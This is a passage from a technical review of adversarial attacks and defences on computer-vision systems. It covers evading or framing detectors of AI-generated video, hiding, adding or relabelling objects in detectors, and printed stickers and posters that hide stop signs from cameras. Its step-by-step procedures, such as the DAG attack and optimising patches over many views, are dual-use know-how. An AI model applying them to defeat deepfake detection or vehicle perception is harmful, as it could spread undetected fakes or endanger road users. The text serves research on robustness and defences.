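| Altered block | 50, 61, 71, 80 | | |
| Candidate A | 51, 60, 70, 81 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Candidate B | 50, 61, 71, 81 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The codec first chooses candidate A as the best match. Raising two pixels by one gray level makes candidate B match better, which changes the stored motion even though the movement in the scene is the same.

Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that an attack cannot change a motion vector if the gap in matching error between the best and second-best candidates exceeds 4ε, where ε is the most the attacker can change any pixel in either frame. Such an attack changes the difference between any two pixels by at most 2ε. Each candidate's matching error therefore changes by at most 2ε, and the gap between two candidates by at most 4ε. If ε is one gray level, the gap must exceed four gray levels.

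Few blocks have gaps that large. The researchers compared every block with candidates up to eight pixels away in real and generated clips from all three collections. The median gap was between 0.15 and 0.34 gray levels, and only 5% to 11% of blocks were guaranteed to keep their vectors at a budget of one. H.264 also searches positions between pixels, whose values it calculates by blending neighbouring pixels. Blending can magnify a perturbation, so in the worst case a block's gap has to exceed 7.28 gray levels to guarantee that its vector stays the same.

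The remaining 89% to 95% of blocks have no guarantee, but an attacker may not be able to change them all, or to change them in a way that misleads the detector. Many near ties involve adjacent positions, so a switch may move the vector by only one pixel. In the two general collections, 16% to 25% of blocks were guaranteed not to shift by two pixels or more.

MV-MobileNet also shows that unstable vectors do not always lead to failure. On GenVidBench, where only 6% to 7% of blocks have the guarantee, the detector flagged 95.6% of generated clips without attack and 72.0% when attacked at two gray levels. On AIGVDBench, the rate fell from 56.9% to 5.7%. The difference may come from the data or from the search for attacks. Against detectors that use only motion vectors, the researchers had to use either gradients from a smooth substitute for the codec's block matching or black-box searches of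 1,000 queries through the real codec, and both methods can miss attacks that exist.

### Tau-Anchor

Tau-Anchor, Cakiroglu and colleagues' own detector, averages the embeddings of 11 frames and does not use motion vectors. Its encoder, Δ-CLIP, had already learned to resist perturbations through large-scale training on attacked images. The researchers retrained the last four of its 32 layers on attacked clips, in which perturbations pushed generated video towards "real" and real video towards "generated". They also added a loss term that pushes up the scores of attacked generated clips, most strongly those near or below the threshold.

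For comparison, they tested two designs that other teams had built to resist attacks on still images. The design by Sina Mavali and colleagues adds a simple classifier to a hardened encoder. It was tested once with an encoder hardened at four gray levels and once with Δ-CLIP. The design by Abu Taib Mohammed Shahjahan and colleagues combines image content with the noise that a filter removes from each frame. The table gives the share of clips flagged at each budget, which is measured in gray levels.

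| Detector | Generated, no attack | Evasion, 1 | Evasion, 2 | Evasion, 4 | Framing, 1 | Framing, 2 | Framing, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-Anchor | 77.9% | 73.1% | 66.8% | 58.5% | 12.4% | 14.1% | 22.2% |
| Mavali, encoder hardened at 4 levels | 39.4% | 33.9% | 28.9% | 23.9% | 21.7% | 30.4% | 62.3% |
| Mavali, Δ-CLIP | 18.2% | 13.5% | 13.0% | 9.9% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 10.1% |
| Shahjahan | 23.3% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% | 91.3% | 97.1% | 98.6% |

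Tau-Anchor's AUC without an attack was 0.94. Under an attack of two gray levels, it still flagged about 86% of the generated clips it had flagged before the attack. At that budget, it flagged 99.6% of all clips from SANA-Video but only 40.1% of all clips from LTX-Video. Framing at two gray levels raised its false alarm rate on the attacked clips from 8% to 14%. The classifier on Δ-CLIP was harder to frame, but it caught fewer than one in five fakes even without an attack.

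The hardened encoder accounts for most of the robustness. On AIGVDBench, the CLIP probe and the simple classifier on Δ-CLIP had nearly the same typical margin, but an attack of one gray level had about 130 times less reach against the Δ-CLIP classifier. Retraining the last layers increased margin and reach by similar factors, so its main benefit was better detection of unaltered fakes.

The new loss term adds less. When Cakiroglu and colleagues kept the encoder and retraining but used a standard adversarial-training loss, the detector flagged 69.1% of generated clips attacked at two gray levels, compared with 69.2% for Tau-Anchor on the same clips. At four gray levels, the figures were 55.1% and 59.3%. Tau-Anchor also did better at four levels when the researchers trained each version three times, so the gap is probably not due to chance in a single training run.

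Attacking only one frame was even less effective than the three-frame attack described earlier. At a budget of 32 gray levels, it evaded Tau-Anchor on 3% of AIGVDBench clips, compared with 8% for three frames.

These results come from a preprint in which the researchers test their own detector on their own benchmark, but they fixed Tau-Anchor's settings before building CivicBench, so they could not tune the final detector to it. They also ran an adaptive version of PGD to check whether PGD was too weak. Of 196 generated clips, the adaptive version hid only one that PGD had not hidden at the same or a lower budget.

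The choice of training data affects the results more. Two of the eight CivicBench generators also produced clips for AIGVDBench, and two others are newer versions of generators used there. When trained on AIGVDBench, Tau-Anchor also did well on the four unfamiliar generators, with an AUC of 0.96. Training it instead on GenVidBench, whose generators date from 2023, lowered its AUC on CivicBench to 0.79, slightly below STREAM's 0.81, and reduced the share of generated clips it flagged without an attack from 77.9% to 29.9%. On DF26, the version trained on AIGVDBench reached an AUC of only 0.72 against fakes made from text prompts.

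### Attacks after re-encoding

Cakiroglu and colleagues imitated an upload by compressing the successful attack clips with H.264 at its default quality. They also tried a harsher conversion that shrank each clip to a height of 360 pixels, compressed it more strongly and enlarged it again. The table gives the share of successful attacks that still worked afterwards.

| Detector and attack | Default H.264 | Harsher conversion |
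|---|---|---|
| STREAM, evasion | 74% | 45% |
| STREAM, framing | 53% | 20% |
| Tau-Anchor, evasion | 84% | 14% |

All the successful framings of Tau-Anchor also survived default H.264 compression. Re-encoding alone changed STREAM's classification of 19% of the same generated clips, so some of its missed fakes are unrelated to the attack. Re-encoding changed its classification of only 1% of the real clips, so the perturbation explains nearly all the surviving framings.

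An attacker who expects the harsher conversion can optimise for it, and the researchers tested this with the Square attack. At four gray levels, the attack made STREAM flag 38% of real clips as generated. Against Tau-Anchor, it made none of 34 generated clips pass as real, and the detector flagged no real clips beyond the 5% it flagged after conversion alone.

The Tau-Anchor result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. All 34 attempts failed, but the true evasion rate could still be about 8%. The search made only 1,000 queries at each budget and used no gradients, so a gradient-based attack optimised over blurs and shifts, like that of Hussain and colleagues, might succeed more often. The attacker altered the 11 frames after the system had resized and selected them. Someone uploading a file would have to account for those steps, which could make the attack harder.

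### Random damage is a different test

Some studies call a detector robust to attack after testing it only on damaged clips. *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its detector, FORGE, withstands four attack methods. These mask parts of the video, crop it or keep fewer frames, but none of the changes is chosen to make FORGE err. FORGE's training is adversarial in a different sense. It perturbs the detector's internal features to stop it from relying on traces of particular generators, which should help it recognise videos from new generators.

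Ben Hayun and colleagues report that their detector, STALL, is robust to common image perturbations and changes in frame rate. Such tests matter because videos lose quality as people share them. But they measure average performance under damage that isn't chosen to exploit the detector's weaknesses, whereas an attacker looks for the most harmful change within a set limit.

SpInShield performed much worse against a PGD attack than on videos that had been shared online or re-encoded. Gu and colleagues uploaded videos to YouTube and TikTok and downloaded them again, and the detector's AUC on these copies was 0.90. The AUC was still 0.83 after they re-encoded videos three times with strong compression and noise removal, reducing the frame rate from 25 to 10 frames per second before restoring it. The PGD attack lowered the AUC to 0.65 without changing any pixel value by more than four gray levels.

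## Laboratory attacks on object detectors in single images

Forgery detectors and action-recognition models assign one label to a frame or clip, but an object detector returns a list of labelled boxes. An attacker may want to remove boxes, add them or change their labels. Researchers have mostly studied these attacks on single photographs, where no tracker can use neighbouring frames to make up for a missed object.

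### From pixels to a list of boxes

A detector's backbone, usually a network first trained to classify images, turns the picture into feature maps. These are grids of numbers, with each cell summarising one part of the image. The detection layers after the backbone turn these features into boxes, scores and labels.

One-stage detectors locate and label objects in a single pass. YOLOv3 divides a 416 by 416 image into grids of 13 by 13, 26 by 26 and 52 by 52 cells and predicts three boxes per cell. This gives 10,647 candidate boxes per image, most of them on background. In a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN, a region proposal network selects regions, which the second stage refines and labels.

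Both types rely on non-maximum suppression to delete boxes that overlap a higher-scoring box by more than a set limit. DETR detectors, a newer type, use a transformer that outputs a fixed number of predictions. Training matches each object to a single prediction, so these detectors do not need suppression.

To hide an object, a single perturbation has to push all of the object's candidates below the threshold. In an invented example, two overlapping candidates both score 3.5 above the threshold and depend on the same four pixels. Candidate A's weights are 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, and candidate B's are 0.4, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.3. The budget is four gray levels.

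| Perturbation | Candidate A, relative to threshold | Candidate B, relative to threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | +3.5 |
| −4, +4, −4, +4: strongest against A | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| −4, +4, +4, +4: strongest against the sum | −0.5 | −1.3 |

The attack on A alone leaves B above the threshold, so the detector still finds the object. The attack on the sum lowers A's score less, but it pushes both scores below the threshold. This works because the candidates' weights have the same sign on three of the four pixels. Real candidates for the same object use many of the same features, so their gradients probably also largely agree. That would make thousands of candidates much easier to suppress than thousands of unrelated labels.

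### Losses for hiding, adding and relabelling objects

A detector's training loss adds up errors in objectness, box position and size, and class: L = L_obj + L_box + L_class. Chow and colleagues used this same loss to build attacks with different aims.

| Aim | Search |
|---|---|
| Hide objects | Minimise L_obj, with an empty list as the target |
| Add false objects | Maximise L_obj, with an empty list as the target |
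| Change labels | Minimise L, with the original boxes and new labels as the target |
| Cause any error | Maximise L, with the correct list as the target |

For the attacks in the first two rows, a common objectness loss is −Σ log(1 − Cᵢ), where Cᵢ is the objectness of candidate i. A candidate at 0.9 adds 2.3 to this sum and one at 0.1 adds 0.1. Minimising the sum therefore acts most strongly to lower the objectness of the candidates that the detector is most likely to report, and maximising it raises objectness throughout the image. The rest of the attack works like PGD.

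### The first systematic attacks

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, attacked Faster R-CNN in what they believed was the first systematic study of the subject. They had to deal with a moving target, because perturbing the image also changes which regions the first stage proposes. If an attack fools the detector only on the original proposals, the detector may still label new ones correctly. Their white-box attack, DAG, works as follows:

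1. Raise the overlap limit in the proposal network's suppression step from 0.70 to 0.90. This keeps about 3,000 proposals per image instead of about 300, so nearly every plausible box lies within a few pixels of one of them.
2. Select the proposals that overlap a real object and give its class a score above 0.1.
3. Assign each selected proposal a wrong class.
4. For all selected proposals that the detector still labels correctly, add up the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong class. Change the image to lower this sum, by at most half a gray level per step.
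5. Repeat step 4 until the detector mislabels all the selected proposals, or for at most 150 steps.

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on four versions of Faster R-CNN, using 4,952 test images from PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 classes of object. The attack cut mean average precision (mAP) from 58.7–72.1% to 2.0–5.9%. It took 41 to 47 steps on average, depending on the backbone. When they shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbations, mAP fell by less than half a percentage point, so the attack depends on the pattern of the changes, not just their size.

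The changes were typically 0.4 to 0.7 of a gray level per pixel, with the three colours combined. Rounding to whole gray levels would erase many of them, so the attack might be weaker on a saved file.

DAG needs a proposal network, so it cannot directly attack one-stage detectors. Chow and colleagues' attacks work on both types. The table gives mAP after ten attack steps, with each pixel value changed by at most eight gray levels. The relabelling attack tried to make the detector choose the most likely wrong class. COCO is a larger collection of photographs, with 80 classes.

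| Detector and test images | No attack | Any error | Hiding | Appearing | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 backbone, VOC | 83.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet backbone, VOC | 71.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| SSD, 300-pixel input, VOC | 76.1% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| SSD, 512-pixel input, VOC | 79.8% | 0.7% | 6.2% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 67.4% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
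| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 backbone, COCO | 54.2% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 5.4% |

No detector design resisted the attacks. The appearing attack reduced average precision to near zero. False boxes that rank below the real ones do not change average precision, so either the false boxes outranked the real ones or the real ones disappeared as well. Changing the confidence threshold would not have helped much, since the hiding attack sharply reduced the number of boxes at every threshold the researchers tried.

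Making the detector assign a specific wrong label was harder than making it assign any wrong label. When the attack targeted the class the detector scored as least likely, nearly all objects received a wrong label, but fewer than 80% received the targeted one.

### Perturbations fast enough for video

These searches take too long for live video. On Faster R-CNN, Chow and colleagues' untargeted attack took about 1.5 seconds per image, and DAG took almost eight. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018) therefore used a generator network that produces the perturbation directly. They trained it to disrupt the features from the detector's backbone and to make the detector mislabel proposals. They tested this attack, UEA, on PASCAL VOC and the video collection ImageNet VID, and reported that it was 1,000 times faster than existing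 attacks.

Chow and colleagues compared UEA with three other attacks on the same Faster R-CNN, whose mAP without an attack was 67.4%. RAP, by Yuezun Li and colleagues, disrupts the proposal network. The times include 0.14 seconds for detection itself.

| Attack | mAP under attack | Time per image | Largest change (gray levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow, any error | 2.6% | 1.68 s | 8 |
| DAG | 3.6% | 7.99 s | 6 |
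| RAP | 4.8% | 4.04 s | 21 |
| UEA | 18.1% | 0.17 s | 87 |

Excluding detection time, UEA needs about 0.03 seconds per image, roughly the interval between frames at 30 frames per second. UEA is therefore a few hundred times faster than DAG in this test, not 1,000 times. Its perturbations are much larger than DAG's. The test put UEA at a disadvantage, because its generator works at 300 by 300 pixels and the perturbation had to be enlarged to 600 by 600. When the detector also ran at 300 by 300, UEA cut mAP to 3.9%.

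UEA transferred better than the other attacks. Perturbations made for Faster R-CNN lowered the mAP of the smaller SSD model from 76.1% to 47.1%, while those from the other three attacks lowered it by at most one point. Chow and colleagues attribute this to UEA's larger perturbations, and only a comparison using perturbations of equal size could show whether the method itself helps. They tested it only on photographs, so their results don't establish whether it would keep an object hidden over successive frames.

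### Whether attacks follow the backbone

If the backbone causes most of the weakness, an attack should transfer between detectors that share one, and detectors should inherit the vulnerability of image classifiers. Xie and colleagues found early support for this in experiments where sharing a backbone design mattered more than sharing a task. Perturbations they computed on a VGG-16 segmentation network, which labels every pixel, lowered the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with the same type of backbone from 68.9% to 56.3%. Perturbations from a Faster R-CNN with a ZFNet backbone lowered it only to 66.6%.

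*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) reports a broader test on 1,000 road scenes, with 40 steps of PGD and a perturbation limit of 16 gray levels. The table shows the effect of perturbations computed on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. RetinaNet is a one-stage detector, ResNet-101 is a deeper version of ResNet-50, and PVT and Swin are transformer backbones.

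| Target detector | Backbone | mAP, no attack | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (the source) | ResNet-50 | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 2.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 30.3% | 7.5% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-101 | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| RetinaNet | PVT | 29.8% | 12.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | Swin | 31.8% | 17.0% |

Replacing the detection parts barely weakened the attack, while replacing the backbone with a transformer let the detector keep about half its mAP. But the transformers were not robust, since PGD computed directly on the two detectors in the last rows cut their mAP to 0.04% and 1.5%. None of these studies covers open-vocabulary detectors, which detect the objects named in a text prompt.

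Attacks do not necessarily transfer between detectors that share a backbone design. Chow and colleagues' Faster R-CNN and SSD models all use VGG-16, yet perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN lowered the two SSD models' mAP by less than two points. Resizing explains part of this. When the same Faster R-CNN ran at 300 by 300 pixels, its mAP under perturbations computed at 600 by 600 was 50.2%, so resizing images for the smaller SSD model removes much of the perturbations' effect. But at 500 by 500 they still cut Faster R-CNN's mAP to 15.1%, so resizing cannot explain why the 512-pixel SSD was almost unaffected. Chen and colleagues also used twice the budget and four times as many steps as Chow and colleagues, which may have helped their attacks transfer.

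Their results also include an exception. Perturbations from a segmentation model with a Swin backbone lowered the Swin-based Faster R-CNN's score from 31.8% to 22.4%, but those from RetinaNet with ResNet-50 lowered it further, to 11.5%.

### Hardening the backbone

Training experiments give clearer evidence of the backbone's role. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) compared Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector FCOS, and the transformer-based detector DN-DETR. They started each detector from either an ordinary backbone or one already adversarially trained as an ImageNet classifier, then trained the whole detector on attacked images.

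The table gives mAP on COCO before and after a 20-step PGD attack on the classification loss that changes each pixel by at most four gray levels. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half. The ordinary detectors in the first row use ResNet-50.

| Training and backbone | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.2% → 0.1% | 60.9% → 1.4% | 61.9% → 0.2% |
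| Adversarial, ordinary ResNet-50 | 41.2% → 18.6% | 35.6% → 17.7% | 44.8% → 18.4% |
| Adversarial, hardened ResNet-50 | 49.3% → 25.5% | 46.6% → 25.2% | 49.1% → 27.7% |
| Adversarial, hardened ConvNeXt-T | 55.4% → 32.4% | 53.8% → 31.7% | 52.0% → 32.0% |

A hardened backbone improved all three designs, both with and without an attack. In a separate test on VOC with an attack strength of eight gray levels, Li and colleagues changed only the backbone's starting weights, keeping the optimiser and learning rate the same, and the mAP of Faster R-CNN under attack rose from 19.0% to 29.0%. Freezing the hardened backbone and training only the detection parts gave 28.8%, so nearly all of the gain came from robustness that the backbone had acquired as a classifier. Detection training can also destroy this robustness. With a different optimiser and the backbone learning at the full rate, mAP under attack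 was only 21.2%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the detection parts may not be critical once the backbone is robust. The table supports this: with the same hardened backbone, the three designs differ by at most 2.5 points under attack. But when the attack also targeted box positions and weighted classes differently, mAP ranged from 24.0% for FCOS to 29.3% for Faster R-CNN. Switching to ConvNeXt-T added 3.5 to 6.6 points under that attack, so the detection parts mattered about as much as the choice between the two backbones.

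The researchers also moved computation from the detection parts into a deeper ConvNeXt backbone. This raised mAP under the classification attack by 0.8 to 1.6 points without slowing the detectors.

The closest comparison with image classifiers uses the same two backbones. With perturbations of up to four gray levels, the hardened ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T classify 36.4% and 48.8% of ImageNet images correctly under AutoAttack. This 12.4-point gap between the classifiers corresponds to a gap of only 4.3 to 6.9 points between the detectors, so robustness carries over in part. The gaps are not directly comparable, because mAP also depends on where the boxes are, and the AutoAttack used on the classifiers is stronger than the 20-step PGD used on the detectors.

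Without a defence, detectors and classifiers both fail almost completely at this budget. Defended ConvNeXt detectors keep about 60% of their unattacked mAP, while the best defended ImageNet classifier keeps 79% of its unattacked accuracy. This suggests that detectors are harder to defend, but the comparison is uneven because the classifier is the best of many models and the detectors use a small backbone.

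Small objects may be part of the difficulty. Faster R-CNN with the hardened ResNet-50 kept 55% of its precision on large objects under attack and 37% on small ones. Most of the errors the attack caused were missed objects and boxes drawn around background.

### What adversarial training costs

The main drawback of adversarial training is lower precision on unaltered images. For the Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone in the COCO table, it lowered mAP on these images by 21 points when the backbone was ordinary and by 13 when it was hardened. Hardening the backbone takes three or four times as long as ordinary training on ImageNet, although developers can download hardened networks. Li and colleagues kept the second stage of training about as fast as normal by using each gradient to update both the perturbation and the detector. Training with ten full PGD steps per update took many times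 longer and gave almost the same robustness.

RobustDet, a 2022 defence that seemed to avoid the loss of precision, failed when Li and colleagues retested it with smaller attack steps. It uses a separate component to tell attacked images from clean ones and adjusts the detector's processing to match. Its developers reported an mAP of 41.5% under an attack on the classification loss that could change each pixel by up to eight gray levels. Their attack moved pixels by the full eight levels in each step. Li and colleagues used the released code and model and changed only the step size, to a quarter of that. RobustDet's mAP fell from 75.4% without an attack to 0.7%, slightly below the 1.3% of an undefended detector. The component recognised large perturbations, but an attacker could get past it with several small steps. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a study of defences against printed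 patches, adds that RobustDet must be trained from scratch on a lot of data.

Chen and colleagues leave the detector unchanged and compare its boxes with those of a segmentation model. Two boxes, one from each model, agree if they overlap enough and have the same label. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the shares of each model's boxes that agree, and a low score triggers an alarm. For example, if the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation model finds eight and six pairs agree, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67.

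For all 30 pairs of models, the score distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an AUC above 0.85, and as high as 0.999. Even when a perturbation transferred, the two models usually made different mistakes. But each perturbation targeted only one of the models. An attacker who knew about the check would try to make both produce the same wrong boxes, so the AUC could be much lower. The check also requires running a second model on every frame.

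### Limiting how far the output can move

Another approach limits the reach of any attack by design. A network g is L-Lipschitz if

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

for every image x and perturbation δ, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean size, the square root of the sum of squares. The output can then move by at most L times the size of the perturbation. The limits of successive layers multiply, so ten layers that can each double a change allow a factor of 1,024, while ten layers with a limit of one allow no growth at all.

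In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the SSD detector mostly from layers with a Lipschitz limit of one, but left the part that predicts box coordinates unconstrained. A second version, SLipSSD, rescales the layers to gain precision, which loosens the limit. The table gives mAP under two white-box attacks on KITTI, which contains driving scenes, and LARD, which contains runways seen from approaching aircraft. The budget is the Euclidean size of the whole perturbation, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

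| Test images and budget | Detector | No attack | PGD on classification | Hiding attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 3 | SSD | 78.7% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| VOC, 3 | SLipSSD | 65.1% | 7.4% | 19.5% |
| VOC, 3 | LipSSD | 56.6% | 16.6% | 37.4% |
| KITTI, 1 | SSD | 79.8% | 22.9% | 32.7% |
| KITTI, 1 | SLipSSD | 80.0% | 53.8% | 76.3% |
| KITTI, 1 | LipSSD | 76.8% | 65.3% | 75.9% |
| LARD, 1 | SSD | 95.1% | 2.6% | 16.0% |
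| LARD, 1 | SLipSSD | 95.4% | 17.2% | 24.4% |
| LARD, 1 | LipSSD | 94.8% | 22.4% | 47.7% |

The perturbation allowed on KITTI is tiny, though the results look strong. Spread evenly over a 1,024 by 1,024 colour image, a perturbation of size 1 changes each value by about 0.14 of a gray level. An attacker who confines it to an area of 100 by 100 pixels can change each value there by about 1.5 levels. On the smaller VOC images, a perturbation of size 3 spread evenly also changes each value by about 1.5 levels. Changing every value in those images by eight levels would take a perturbation more than five times as large, so these figures are not comparable with those for adversarial training at eight gray levels.

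LipSSD loses 22 points of mAP on unaltered VOC images but only three on KITTI. Lébé and colleagues suggest that VOC is harder and that a pretrained backbone might help, since the constraints prevent them from using existing pretrained backbones. LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as an ordinary SSD but is no slower at detection. They did not apply the method to transformer detectors because limiting the self-attention layers remains an open problem.

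They also combined SLipSSD with adversarial training and compared it with an adversarially trained SSD at a budget of 5. The combination's mAP was slightly lower without an attack (61.2%, against 64.1%) and under the two attacks used in training, but 1.6 to 15.3 points higher under four other attacks. The constraints therefore seem to make the protection from adversarial training less specific to familiar attacks.

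### Certified methods

LipSSD's robustness has only been measured empirically, and a better attack could lower it. A certified method proves that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the result by more than a given amount. Such a proof is more complicated for detectors than for classifiers because it has to cover the number of boxes, their positions and labels, and the filtering that follows.

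Lébé and colleagues describe two formal methods of limited scope. Noémie Cohen and colleagues calculate the worst possible overlap between the predicted and true boxes for detectors that find a single object. Nirala and Sarkar certify a modified YOLOv2 that finds runways in crops of 128 by 128 pixels.

Median smoothing, by Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues, gives guarantees for both box coordinates and classes. It runs the detector on many copies of the image with random noise and takes the median of each coordinate. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the perturbation has a Euclidean size of at most σ/2, then, apart from sampling error, the attacker can move the median no further than the 31st or 69th percentile of the values from noisy copies of the unattacked image. For example, if those percentiles put the left edge of a box at pixels 98 and 105, the edge will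 stay between them.

The guarantee requires a lot of computation. Chiang and colleagues ran the detector 2,000 times for each image. Chow and colleagues measured 0.03 seconds per image for YOLOv3, and at that speed 2,000 runs would take a minute if done one after another. According to Li and colleagues, certified methods for detectors work only against very small perturbations.

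## Printed patterns filmed by a moving camera

In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether a pattern printed on a road sign could fool an object detector, because the attacker controls neither the camera's position nor the pixels it records.

### The dispute of 2017

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) doubted that printed adversarial patterns would fool object detectors. They altered photographs of stop signs to fool YOLO, printed them on A4 paper, and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints are much smaller than real signs, these distances correspond to a few metres on the road. The table gives the share of prints in which YOLO still detected a stop sign.

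| Print | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One gradient step of 51 gray levels | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative search, similar to PGD | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS, which favours small changes | 34% | 33% |

The iterative attack more than halved the detection rate at half a metre but made no difference at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues concluded that distance destroys the perturbation because the camera no longer resolves its fine detail. But YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered prints from 1.5 metres, so there were few detections for an attack to prevent. Some coarser patterns, computed for a sign classifier, worked better from farther away. One set, tested on only 30 prints, lowered YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at half a metre and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres.

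Researchers at OpenAI replied to the objection about distance and angle with a picture of a cat that they had optimised over many sizes, an early use of expectation over transformation. An image classifier mislabelled the cat at several sizes, and also mislabelled a second version when it was rotated. This answered the objection, but only for classifiers.

Ivan Evtimov and colleagues printed stop signs that fooled sign classifiers in video from a moving car. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on those videos. Both detectors recognized the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates and considered the effects too strong to need a significance test.

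Lu and colleagues attributed the difference to cropping. Evtimov's team had cut each sign out of the frame and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it. This removes most of the effect of distance and some of the effect of angle. A detector has to locate the sign, and its boxes are seldom exact, so the pattern's position within them varies. The detector also uses the sign's surroundings, which cropping removes. But Evtimov's team had computed the signs for two classifiers, so the result shows only that these patterns did not transfer to detectors.

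### One pattern for many views

Later in 2017, Lu and colleagues built patterns for Faster R-CNN itself, as follows:

1. Film 22 approaches to stop signs, take five frames from each video, and mark the sign's eight corners by hand. Use 12 of the videos to compute the pattern.
2. Project a single pattern onto the sign in every training frame and adjust it to the brightness there.
3. Find the highest stop-sign score of any box in each frame and average these scores.
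4. Map the gradients from all the frames back onto the pattern, average them, and change each value of the pattern by one gray level to lower the score.
5. Repeat, usually until the pattern fools the detector on more than 90% of a separate set of frames.

With the patterns inserted digitally, Faster R-CNN detected the sign in only 12 of 260 frames, including one of 62 from the test videos. The paper reports that YOLO was fooled about half the time, but its table shows YOLO missed the sign in only 29% of frames. It missed the sign in 55% of frames with trees in the background and 12% of those with sky.

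Small changes did not work across views. In a similar test on a face detector, a faint pattern hid the face in all 60 training frames but in only 4 of 20 test frames. A much stronger pattern hid it in 19 of the 20 test frames.

Lu and colleagues then printed three sign patterns, stuck them on a real stop sign, and filmed them from a passing car. They also filmed an unaltered sign nearby. The table gives the share of frames in which Faster R-CNN detected each sign.

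| Pattern | Inserted digitally | Printed and filmed | Unaltered sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 65% | 58% |
| Second | 9% | 43% | 48% |
| Third, with the most extreme changes | 3% | 37% | 74% |

The first two patterns worked almost perfectly on digital frames but had little or no clear effect when printed and filmed. The detector missed the sign with the first pattern in 35% of frames, which would have looked like an effect of the pattern without the unaltered sign for comparison. The unaltered sign was 20 inches across and the altered one 30 inches. A smaller sign is harder to detect, so the test probably understates the effect of all three patterns. The third pattern clearly worked in some conditions. In one set of frames with trees behind the sign, the detector found the sign with this pattern in one of 35 frames, compared with 29 of 35 for the unaltered sign.

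### Posters and stickers on stop signs

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues adapted their earlier attack on sign classifiers to the detector YOLOv2. The attack lowers the highest stop-sign probability among the detector's 1,805 candidate boxes. In early trials, the pattern failed when the sign moved to another part of the image, so the researchers placed and rotated the sign at random during optimisation. They also penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce and sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The smoother patterns worked from farther away.

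The researchers tested a poster covering a whole stop sign and a pair of rectangular stickers. Each video began 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign and ended when the sign left the picture. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector detected no stop sign.

| Pattern | YOLOv2, indoors | YOLOv2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
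| Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The researchers did not use Faster R-CNN to compute the patterns, so its results measure how well the patterns transfer to another detector. They gave no rates for an unaltered sign, which makes the lower figures hard to interpret. Their version of Faster R-CNN reported only boxes with a confidence of at least 80%, so it may have missed an ordinary sign in some frames too. The stickers often failed when only part of the sign was in view, because some of the pattern was missing.

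Eykholt and colleagues also tried an appearing attack. They put several copies of a sticker on a cupboard and a wall, and YOLOv2 falsely detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The attack's success varied with the sticker's size, the surroundings and the camera's movement. The researchers had spent much less time optimising this attack.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, extended the tests to distances of up to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees. For the hiding attack, they put stickers over 20% to 25% of a real stop sign. For the appearing attack, they made a poster with one pattern nested inside another, so that the centre worked at close range and the whole poster worked from farther away. They measured the share of frames in each video in which the attack fooled the detector, and also reported this share for the attack's best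 100 consecutive frames (3.3 seconds).

The two attacks worked best at different distances. The hiding attack succeeded on an average of 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres. Some of its success at long range may be due to misses that would have happened without the attack, since distant signs are harder to detect. The appearing attack succeeded on more than 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day, but in sunshine it weakened rapidly beyond 15 metres.

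The surroundings mattered as much as distance. The next table shows the success rates of the hiding attack on a sign with and without its pole.

| Detector and test | Indoors, no pole | Indoors, with pole | Outdoors, no pole | Outdoors, with pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, filmed | 100% | 92.4% | 76.6% | 53% |
| YOLOv3, digital | 97% | 89% | 87% | 73% |
| Faster R-CNN, filmed | 91.1% | 75.1% | 81% | 67% |
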